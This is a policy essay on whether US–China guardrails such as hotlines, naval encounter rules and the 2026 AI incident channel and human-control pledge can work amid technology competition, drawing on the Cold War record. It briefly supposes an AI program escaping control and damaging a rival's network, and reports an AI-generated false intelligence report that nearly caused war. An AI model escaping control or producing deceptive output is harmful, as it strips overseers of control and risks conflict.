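# Can US–China guardrails on AI and military crises work while the two countries escalate over technology?

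## What the guardrails are and what it would mean for them to work

US–China guardrails are arrangements meant to keep the two countries' rivalry from becoming a war that neither chose. They include telephone lines between military headquarters, rules for warships and aircraft that meet at close range, regular meetings between the two presidents, and promises to keep a person in charge of certain weapons. In September 2026 the governments agreed to add a channel for safety warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Alongside this diplomacy, the two countries continue to compete over chips, computing power and AI models, and neither has offered to stop.

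In one week of November 2026, the United States tightened its technology controls on China and reported an agreement with it on military AI. On 15 November BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule against Chinese companies that get round American chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same day. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that competition over the technology would not affect the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that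 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The public record of the Shenzhen talks gives Bessent's assurance little support. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have said more during the talks. Still, only the US government has described a commitment about war, and it tightened its chip controls the same week, so it is fair to ask what these arrangements can do.

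### The vocabulary

Diplomats use "guardrail" to mean an arrangement between rivals that keeps competition from turning into war by accident, without limiting the competition itself. Like a guardrail on a road, it matters only once someone has lost control.

Most of the guardrails that Washington has sought are confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and make it easier for rivals to communicate. For example, a state may choose to announce a missile test in advance so that its rivals don't mistake the launch for an attack, but it remains free to test as often as it likes.

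Arms control goes further, because it limits the weapons or their use and normally includes some way to check. Two farms that share a well have something similar if they cap how much each may draw and use a meter that both can read. Lonergan says the September 2026 arrangements on AI are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they include no verification or enforcement. So it would be unfair to fault the AI channel for failing to slow the race.

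A hotline is a direct line kept open for emergencies, like the telephone in a lift. The telephone is easy to install, but it only helps if someone answers at any hour and can send an engineer.

All of these guardrails address the danger of inadvertent escalation. For example, ships from two navies might collide, with each side reading the collision as an attack. Lonergan lists "accidental" escalation alongside the inadvertent kind, and some theorists distinguish the two. For judging guardrails, one term can cover both, because in each case the conflict grows out of something that neither government decided on.

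### Who can speak for each side

An agreement is worth what the people who made it can deliver, and on both sides several institutions have a hand in this.

In Washington the president decides, and the National Security Council coordinates the departments. The Pentagon commands the forces and would be the American end of a military hotline. The Treasury leads on AI diplomacy. Bessent chaired the first round of talks in September with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The Treasury also had a hand in the November restrictions. BIS's announcement describes the chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual phrase as a sign that the agencies had split over whether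 to issue the rule. Bessent later played down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Chinese negotiators are therefore discussing AI safety with the head of a department that helped write the restrictions.

In Beijing, the split is between the government and the armed forces. The foreign ministry issues protests and manages diplomacy, and the commerce ministry handles trade; both objected to the chip rule. The AI talks belong to the trade side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a commerce ministry spokesperson placed the first round under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. None of these officials commands military forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. China's defence minister lacks the operational authority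 of the US defence secretary, who is directly below the president in the chain of command.

The mismatch has practical consequences. When Lloyd Austin was US defence secretary, the two governments got into a standoff over which Chinese official should take his call, according to a commentary by Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The AI incident channel could have a similar problem. If the trade officials who negotiated it also operate it, a warning about a malfunctioning PLA system would have to go from He Lifeng's office to the Central Military Commission before anyone could order the forces concerned to hold back.

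### Five kinds of guardrail

Washington has sought five kinds of arrangements with Beijing, and the dangers they address differ enough that success with one is little evidence that the others will work.

| Guardrail | What it consists of | Danger it addresses | Who has to make it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' contact | Summits, calls and letters between the presidents | Each government misjudges what the other intends, and junior officials lack the authority to correct it | The two presidents |
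| Military hotlines | Direct lines between defence officials or commanders | An incident grows in the hours before anyone explains it | The Pentagon; the PLA and the Central Military Commission |
| Rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Common signals, safe distances and manoeuvres to avoid | A collision, or a manoeuvre that looks like the start of an attack | Captains and pilots, and the commanders who give them orders |
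| AI incident warnings | Prompt notice to the other government of a serious AI-related event | One side takes a malfunction, or the act of a system out of control, for a deliberate attack | So far the US Treasury and He Lifeng's team, who lead the talks |
| Human-control pledges | Statements that a person will make certain military decisions | A machine starts or widens an attack before anyone can stop it | The presidents and both military commands |

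Contact between the two leaders was the most active of the five guardrails in 2026. Shenzhen was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, and a fourth was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This guardrail is also the most personal. Trump told Xi that the two countries would "never have a problem" while both men stayed in power, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump then had two years left in office, so a guardrail that depends on both men staying in power would end with his term.

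The AI warnings have a narrower purpose. In a November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, Bessent said that the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstanding between them, and that the channel would let either side alert the other in time, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

Human-control pledges address the pressure to make military decisions quickly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. Without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A person would still sign the order, which would formally satisfy the pledge, but the AI would in effect make the decision.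 Liao also conceded that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how an AI error could start or widen a war. The case for the two AI guardrails therefore rests more on reasoning about what could go wrong than on actual incidents.

### The case for and the case against

Lonergan favours guardrails of this kind. They require little sacrifice, because they take no capability away from anyone. Both governments also have something to fear, above all the entry of AI into decisions about nuclear weapons. Lonergan points out that China itself warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts in its 2021 position paper on military AI. On this view, two rivals can warn each other of accidents without trusting each other or settling anything else, and a worsening rivalry gives them more reason to do it. Lonergan claims only that the measures could lower tension and the risk of accidental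 escalation. Bessent makes the much stronger claim that competition does not affect the pledge.

Thornton makes the sceptics' best argument, though the commentary predates the AI channel by years. American officials tend to assume that both sides gain from being easy to read. In Thornton's account, China's defence posture depends on ambiguity about its capabilities and likely responses, especially over Taiwan. Beijing fears that Washington would take bigger risks if it knew more, whereas "uncertainty acts as a constraint". On this view, Americans who request transparency are asking China to give up part of its deterrent, which explains Chinese reluctance without assuming bad faith or bad manners. RealClearWorld's *U.S. Guardrails With China Are Shaky* makes the case more bluntly, dismissing most guardrail talk as "diplomatic sophistry" in which each side hopes to limit the other's behaviour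 without meaningfully limiting its own.

Thornton's argument could easily lead to the charge that Beijing uses guardrails as bargaining chips, but that is a separate claim. A government may refuse a hotline because it thinks the hotline would be harmful, not because it wants something in return. Thornton still recommends talks on new and destabilising technologies, while expecting them to be hard to arrange.

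The disagreement is about whether clarity is good for both sides, which probably varies by row of the table. If a Chinese AI system malfunctions and damages an American network, Beijing gains nothing from letting Washington believe it was an attack. But when there is a patrol near Taiwan, the PLA may want the Americans to be unsure how it will react. If that is right, agreements to warn each other of AI incidents should be easier to reach and keep than rules for encounters close to China's coast.

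### Four tests

Whether guardrails work depends on what counts as working, and officials on both sides tend to count announcements. Four conditions make a stricter standard:

1. Staffing: the arrangement exists, and someone with the authority to act is at the other end.
2. Use: in a crisis, the two sides actually turn to it.
3. Conduct: forces or AI systems behave differently because of it.
4. Endurance: it keeps running while the two governments escalate elsewhere.

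Staffing is the easiest standard to check from outside. By that standard, the AI incident channel was unfinished in mid-November, about seven weeks after the September summit, because Bessent said the two capitals were still setting up direct lines. UDN reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November.

Whether officials use a guardrail is harder to judge, because a year without a crisis offers no evidence either way. The useful evidence comes from crises, when an official may have reasons not to answer a call: the facts are unclear, senior leaders have not decided what to say, or silence puts pressure on the caller. An arrangement can also be staffed but do little. Thornton writes that the US–China military meetings on avoiding incidents had stopped serving their purpose even before worsening relations ended them.

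A pledge can most easily prove empty by leaving conduct unchanged. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. Evidence of an effect might include new orders to pilots, or a weapon that cannot launch until a named officer authorises it. Even these changes might have happened without the pledge. If American and Chinese commanders already insisted on approving every major strike for their own reasons, a promise to continue would change nothing immediately, though it might make the practice harder to drop later. The absence of accidents is also weak evidence that guardrails work, because accidents are rare with or without them.

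In November 2026, several events were about to test whether the guardrails would last. NDTV noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month, and that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the chip rule. The trade truce ran to 10 January 2027. But surviving these disputes would not by itself show that a guardrail works, because one that requires nothing of anyone will outlast almost any quarrel. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions could survive a chip war because both governments value it, or because neither has had to change any procedures to keep it. Only evidence of how the governments behave can distinguish between those explanations.

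## The theory of crisis guardrails and the Cold War record

The United States and the Soviet Union began building crisis guardrails in 1963. The record of those guardrails is the best evidence on whether such arrangements change how rivals behave. Some theory helps to judge that record, because leaders have used the hotline between Washington and Moscow both to calm crises and to threaten each other.

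### What leaders can do with a channel

Leaders can use a channel to correct a misreading. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the country. According to Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Washington did not ask Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously, and the results were "calamitous". American forces crossed, and China intervened. Beijing might have lied, but Washington would have lost almost nothing by asking.

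The receiver also needs a reason to believe the message, and enemies usually have few. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped much of the theory of nuclear strategy, illustrated the problem with a story from the Greek writer Xenophon, which appears in Isegoria's *Don't speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026). A Greek army was leaving Persia under Persian escort, and each side was watching the other for signs of attack. The Greek commander asked for a meeting, where he said that he saw no hostile intent on the Persian side and had none himself. The Persians used the contact to kill the Greek leaders. In Schelling's view, the Greeks were wrong to think that only trust could remove the danger of distrust. Enemies can still exchange useful messages if the receiver can check them.

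A channel can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile crew on the Chinese coast fires at an American aircraft by mistake. The president's advisers may urge him to destroy the battery before it fires again. If Beijing calls within the hour to say the crew has switched off its radar, which American aircraft can confirm, he has grounds to wait.

In the same call, Beijing could say that nobody in authority had ordered the shot. Leaders may find this hard, because disowning a subordinate means admitting they lost control of him. It is easier when less is at stake. In 1967, for example, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told an American diplomat that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was the government's official position (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*).

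### How a channel can fail

A hotline fails most obviously when nobody answers. USIP's *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict* adds that a government might demand concessions for answering, or that the people on duty might have no authority over the crisis. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing has left several American calls unanswered. They favour a text-only line, an idea they take from the risk analyst Christian Ruhl. A junior officer could acknowledge a written message without replying to it, so the sender would at least know it had arrived.

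Even a hotline that works can do harm if officials expect too much of it. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer*, published in 2022, argued that one more line would give false hope that the United States and China would resolve disputes faster in a crisis. A president who counts on a call getting through may skip precautions he would otherwise take.

A related objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when protected. Freeman and McFarland say that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which embolden American forces to operate more aggressively near China. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes the same fear among Chinese defence scholars. It also lists benefits that Beijing sees in hotlines, including greater safety and a way to signal its intentions, so the fear doesn't amount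 to a rejection. Freeman and McFarland report a separate Chinese objection, that a code of conduct would make American operations near China look legitimate, whether or not American forces took more risks.

### Danger as a deterrent

Schelling also explained why a government might not want to remove the danger. A threat to start a nuclear war over a blockade or a patrol is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can credibly threaten to hold its position while the chance of an accident rises, because that doesn't require it to choose war. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Both sides run the risk, and the side that cares less about the dispute has more reason to back away.

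If Washington thinks a collision near the Chinese coast could escalate, it may send fewer ships and aircraft to patrol there. A hotline that makes escalation less likely also makes those patrols safer to send. So a government that wants foreign patrols to stay away can have a reason to keep collisions dangerous, even though it would suffer in a war too. This is the logic behind the deliberate ambiguity that Susan Thornton attributes to Beijing.

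A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, argues that Beijing exploits this kind of danger in most of its disputes, but has made crisis mechanisms a priority for direct conventional conflict with the US military, where Chinese leaders doubt that they could control events. If so, Beijing's preference for uncertainty weakens as an incident comes closer to war with the United States.

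RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, identifies the assumption that accidental war is a real possibility as the basis of Schelling's strategy. The case for hotlines depends on the same assumption. If governments in practice keep control of events, a hotline prevents little, and uncertainty should also deter little. The claim that hotlines are useless because accidental war is a myth is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing would lose a valuable deterrent by accepting one. Both could be true only if Washington overestimates the danger, because deterrence depends on what the other side believes.

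### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a serious incident between American and Chinese forces has a probability of p = 0.05 in a given year. An incident escalates into war with probability q = 0.04 without a channel and r = 0.01 with one. Each side would lose 1,000 arbitrary units in a war.

Without a channel, each side's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2. With a channel, it is 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5. The channel therefore reduces each side's expected loss by p(q − r) × 1,000 = 1.5.

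Suppose that uncertainty about Chinese reactions keeps some American patrols away, and that their absence is worth 2 to Beijing. If a channel brought those patrols back, Beijing would gain 1.5 in safety and lose 2. It would refuse unless Washington offered a concession worth at least 0.5, perhaps by easing a restriction elsewhere. If the patrols' absence is worth only 1, Beijing gains 0.5 from the channel even without a concession. But the channel is also worth 1.5 to Washington, and Beijing may hold out for a share of that gain.

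These two motives look the same from outside, because in both cases Beijing declines Washington's request for a channel and then asks for something in return. The difference would appear only if Washington convinced Beijing that no concession was coming. Beijing would then accept the channel if it had merely been holding out, but would still refuse if it needed compensation. Washington would find this hard to test, because it can't easily call a hotline urgent while pretending not to need it.

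AI could make a channel more or less valuable. If automated systems respond to an incident before officials understand it, incidents might escalate more often without a channel, say with q = 0.08. A channel that still worked as well as before would be worth 3.5, and Beijing would accept it even if it gave up deterrence worth 2. But faster responses also leave less time for a call. If r rises to 0.07, the channel is worth only 0.5, and Beijing would refuse it even if it gave up deterrence worth just 1. So even if AI makes guardrails more necessary, rivals won't necessarily agree on them. Agreement depends on whether a person can still step in before the next automated response.

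| Case (invented numbers) | Escalation without a channel (q) | Escalation with a channel (r) | Worth of the channel when p = 0.05 | Level of p that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| AI raises the danger, but there is time to call | 0.08 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| AI raises the danger and leaves little time | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.5 | About 0.057 |

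The last column measures the moral-hazard argument, in which the channel makes one side bolder and incidents become more common. The safety gain disappears once p reaches 0.05 × q ÷ r. For an ordinary incident, p would have to quadruple, from 0.05 to 0.20. If it only doubled, the gain would still be 1. But if AI leaves little time to call, one extra incident for every seven would cancel the gain. The moral-hazard objection is therefore weak if the channel works well but serious if it barely works. These calculations leave out the harm from the incidents themselves, such as the deaths of pilots, so the real limits would be somewhat tighter.

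The chance of an incident, p, can rise even if nobody is reckless. Suppose Washington could double its patrols, which would bring a benefit it values at 1 but also double the chance of an incident. Without a channel, the extra patrols would add 2 to its expected loss, so it would not send them. With a channel, they would add only 0.5, so it would send them.

Governments can also try to lower p directly. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make military crises involving AI less likely from those that limit the consequences once a crisis has begun. In the Cold War, rules for ships and aircraft served the first purpose and the hotline served the second. If such rules cut p from 0.05 to 0.02, they would save 1.2 without any channel, and adding a channel would bring the total saving to 1.8.

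### The hotline, 1963

In 1958, according to Simon and Simon, Schelling and *Parade* editor Jess Gorkin first proposed a direct line between the American president and the Soviet premier to officials in Washington. Gorkin raised the idea with John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in 1960, and both showed interest. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962, and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that June. Negotiations stalled until October, when the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war.

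Miller (2020) writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the Cuban missile crisis exposed the inability of the US and Soviet governments to communicate effectively in moments of great danger. They signed the hotline agreement eight months later, in June 1963. Both leaders had already liked the idea, so the crisis seems mainly to have made it more urgent.

The hotline was a teletype because the negotiators feared that a phone call would invite hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations, while a written message would give each side time to think. Technicians tested it on 30 August 1963 with the sentence about the quick brown fox, adding the ten digits to try every key, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. American officials used it that November to send Moscow information about Kennedy's assassination.

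According to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency*, the United States and the Soviet Union later used the hotline in crises including the Six-Day War of 1967, the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Turkey's invasion of Cyprus and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Simon and Simon know of 11 Cold War episodes in which the two countries used the line, while Freeman and McFarland write that they used it "dozens of times". Both could be right if Freeman and McFarland are counting messages, because the leaders exchanged 19 in 1967 alone.

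Those 19 messages are also the only hotline correspondence that scholars can readily consult, so nearly everything known in detail about the line comes from six days in June 1967. Simon and Simon compared the Soviet messages with the hotline's intended purpose. In the weeks before the war, Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, yet neither leader used the hotline. Aleksey Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent the first message six hours after the fighting started, too late to prevent the war. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted it beforehand, partly because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt when Syria and Jordan were already fighting.

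On 6 June the hotline helped to correct a false accusation. Soviet media were claiming that American forces had joined the Israeli attack, and complaints through ordinary diplomats had achieved little. President Lyndon Johnson then pointed out over the hotline that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Kosygin had never believed the claim, and his government could check Johnson's account without relying on his word. It asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the account, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. The Soviet government did not disclose the result, so American diplomats went on rebutting the charge.

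Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Kosygin first heard of the attack from Johnson, over the hotline. He passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so. Johnson's message could have prevented a serious misunderstanding, since the Arms Control Association says the United States used the line during the war to clarify the intentions of its fleet movements.

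On 10 June Kosygin used the same line to send an ultimatum that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat and told Moscow that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mainly to the level-headed American reaction. They also judge that the Soviet gamble succeeded, because it saved Moscow's allies from further losses.

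This exchange moved faster than ordinary diplomacy. A Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch came too late to affect events. If the morning's messages had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have had to decide without that information. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating and loses much of its value when ordinary diplomats can't keep up with it.

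None of this proves that the hotline prevented a war. According to the History.com article *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?*, there is no evidence that anyone used it to avert a nuclear disaster. In a later version of his paper, Miller (2021) defends it as "an insurance policy worth having", while accepting that states can also use hotlines to convey threats. This seems a fair standard for something so cheap, because even a small reduction in the danger of war justifies a hotline as long as it makes no one bolder.

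### Rules for ships and aircraft, 1972

The hotline between Soviet and American leaders did little to stop dangerous encounters between their navies. Through the 1960s, Soviet and American ships bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft flew low over warships and staged mock attacks. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber making repeated passes near the carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

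The historian David Winkler, cited in an article by the U.S. Naval Institute, attributed the incidents to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban crisis, American involvement in Vietnam and the closeness of the two fleets. These are better explanations than moral hazard, although most of the incidents came after the hotline opened, as the moral-hazard argument would predict.

The United States had proposed talks in March 1968, two months before the bomber crash, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at a summit in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other's formations, keep a safe distance from any vessel they were watching, and use agreed signals. It also banned simulated attacks and aerobatics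 over ships, and a 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military vessels. The two navies met every year to review the agreement and kept the details private so that officers could speak freely.

Two years after the agreement took effect, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 to 40 a year, according to Pedrozo. The agreement can't be credited with the whole decline, because relations between the two governments were improving and American forces were leaving Vietnam. The 1973 Arab–Israeli war provides better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean at a time of high tension, and no serious incident occurred between them. This is only one case, but it was a severe test, and commanders on both sides appear to have followed the agreement.

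Relations worsened again in the early 1980s, and there were new incidents in the Sea of Japan. American officers who attended the annual review in 1984 found the Soviet side eager to restore confidence, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the US delegation, thought this was because the Soviet Navy valued the agreement politically, as the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. The Americans, he said, regarded the agreement as technical.

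The Soviet Navy gained prestige by accepting the rules, which corresponds to the payment in the worked example. The Soviet government may have been willing to accept them without it. Soviet ships sailed the world's oceans and operated off both American coasts, so rules that protected American ships near Soviet ones protected Soviet ships too. Uncertainty at sea endangered Soviet patrols as much as it deterred American ones.

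The agreement failed to stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships off Crimea in 1988, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. Until the Soviet Union's last years, the agreement had worked well for encounters on the high seas, where both navies wanted freedom to sail. Off Crimea, however, they disagreed about whether the American ships should have been there.

### The risk reduction centres, 1987

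The two governments replaced the hotline's cables with satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement and added the ability to send images in 1984. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The hotline was for leaders, while the centres gave officials a permanent place to exchange notices about missile launches and other military matters. Lonergan links the centres to the decline of détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, so they grew out of a long deterioration in relations rather than a single crisis.

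The United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents in 2013. Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the US election. So the Cold War arrangements lasted, and governments could adapt them to dangers the negotiators had not considered. The centres are the closest precedent for the AI incident channel, which is also meant to carry notices between officials.

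Lonergan acknowledges that governments can easily abandon such measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. She sees some value even in that, because when a government departs from a shared practice, its rivals receive a warning that something has changed.

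### How far the comparison with China holds

The naval comparison is the weakest part of the Cold War analogy. Soviet and American ships met all over the world, and each navy shadowed the other. American and Chinese forces meet mostly in the seas off China, where the Americans do much of the surveillance and China wants them to leave. A rule against harassing surveillance ships there mainly protects the United States. China therefore gives up more by accepting such a rule than the Soviet Union did and gets less in return.

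Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who took part in talks with China in the 1990s, gave six reasons in 2012 for not copying the 1972 agreement. The most important was that the Soviet Union and the United States shared an interest in freedom of navigation, while American and Chinese interpretations of the law of the sea "cannot be reconciled". He also pointed out that the 1972 agreement bound only armed forces, whereas Chinese law-enforcement vessels and civilian boats did most of the harassing of American ships. Another reason was that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal status, since it had no aircraft carriers and the United States had 11. That reason is weaker now that China has commissioned three, but the dispute over who may sail where remains. Warships and coastguards have become busier in Asian waters, and Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe,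 East Asia and South East Asia*, judge it unclear how effective the existing mechanisms there will be.

The United States and China have also never shared anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Freeman and McFarland cite the argument that mutual fear of a surprise nuclear attack pushed Washington and Moscow towards measures that Beijing, with a smaller arsenal, has had less reason to want. Some experts conclude that only a comparable scare would produce a reliable US–China channel. Freeman and McFarland reply that waiting for one is too risky for both sides, and suggest alternatives such as low-profile meetings between designated officials. Washington and Beijing held regular talks of this kind from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, though neither government formally recognised the other. Freeman and McFarland note that these talks, which may have been little more than shouting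 matches, are credited with reducing the risk of conflict at several points.

### Why AI favours modest measures

The last difference from the Cold War is that software can't be counted like missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a program can do, and developers can copy or change a program overnight. This is central to Lonergan's case for confidence-building measures instead of arms control. She argues that the same AI systems have civilian and military uses, cheating would be hard to detect, and governments don't want to disclose what their systems can do. Governments are also reluctant to accept limits now because they are unsure how valuable military AI will be. She adds that great powers have lost interest in arms control in general. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

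A promise to warn a rival about an accident avoids most of these obstacles, because neither side has to reveal its capabilities. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, had made a similar case five years earlier, arguing that the limits of machine learning could increase the risk of inadvertent conflict. Lonergan writes that in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. Her example makes the danger less hypothetical than Kitsch Liao's remarks suggested.

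A channel would help in such a case only if the government receiving the false report doubted it enough to ask. In 1950 Washington had the right warning and did not ask about it. An official with a convincing but false report has even less reason to call, so each government also needs its own procedures for checking its AI's output. Schelling observed that equipment for preventing false alarms and unauthorised acts is "not competitive", because one side's improvements don't threaten the other. Washington and Beijing could both improve their checks without an agreement.

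Lonergan warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself and distract from the security benefits, but she sees the Cold War record as grounds for some optimism about AI. The record supports a channel for warnings, though AI warnings may be harder to confirm than the most successful messages of 1967, when Soviet ships could check what Johnson said about the American carriers. If Beijing reported that a program had escaped its control and damaged an American network, American investigators might trace the attack to China but be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered it. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence should accompany a warning, such as technical records or a visible shutdown of the system involved.

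## How US–China military channels have performed since 1998

The United States and China set up their first emergency line in 1998, 35 years after Washington and Moscow set up theirs. They later added a telephone link between their defence establishments, rules for ships and aircraft, and several regular meetings. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, complained that when the United States had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. Most of the emergencies on the public record fit his complaint, but Chinese officers did talk in at least two cases. The regular meetings have so far resumed after every break.

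### What the two sides agreed

The presidents' line grew out of a confrontation in 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In April 1998 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link that the leaders could use "whenever the need should arise" (as Freeman and McFarland recount), but neither leader promised to answer it.

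In January 1998 the two militaries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It commits naval and air officers to meet and discuss safety, but it sets no safe distances and bans no manoeuvres. American and Soviet officers held similar reviews after 1972, but they had a set of rules to review. The United States and China had no bilateral rules until 2014.

American defence officials proposed a telephone line between the two defence establishments in the early 2000s, and Beijing agreed to one in February 2008. Relations had been poor in 2007, when China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, scattering debris, and refused to let American warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. The two sides added video calls to the line, known as the defence telephone link, in 2015.

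In 2014 the United States and China signed two non-binding memoranda. Under the first, each side notifies the other of major military activities. The second, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), covers close encounters. Crews are supposed to keep a safe distance, tell each other by radio what they intend to do, and avoid anything that resembles an attack, such as aiming a weapon at the other ship. In 2015 the two militaries added rules for encounters between aircraft.

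The encounter rules do not remove two obstacles that Pedrozo described in 2012. They apply only to naval vessels and military aircraft, and they do not settle the dispute over the law of the sea. Their preamble notes that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, while the United States, which never ratified it, follows customary international law.

Calls between regional commanders would connect the people whose forces meet. China's Eastern Theatre Command covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea, and its Southern Theatre Command covers the South China Sea. Their American counterpart is the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who is based in Hawaii. A researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that a hotline between Hawaii and the Eastern Theatre Command would be welcome but limited, because Beijing has to approve anything a PLA officer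 says.

In the most recent arrangement, the Crisis Communications Working Group, officials discuss how to reach each other quickly in an emergency. According to the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, the group first met by teleconference in October 2020. The US presidential election was days away, and there were rumours that the Trump administration might attack islands in the South China Sea that China claims.

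### Who called and who answered

Seven emergencies since 1998 have left enough evidence to judge whether the two sides managed to talk.

In May 1999, a year after the presidents' line was set up, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, killing three Chinese citizens. The US government said it had chosen the target by mistake, and President Bill Clinton called his Chinese counterpart, Jiang Zemin, to apologise. Jiang would not take the call for several days and suspended military contacts. Many people in China believed the bombing was deliberate, so there was a real danger of a misreading, and the line was meant to carry messages like Clinton's.

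On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese J-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where officials detained its 24 crew members. Freeman and McFarland say that the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador. Passey (2024), in *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War*, says that Prueher could not meet the ministry's officials for 12 hours. In both accounts, Washington went half a day without an explanation from Chinese officials.

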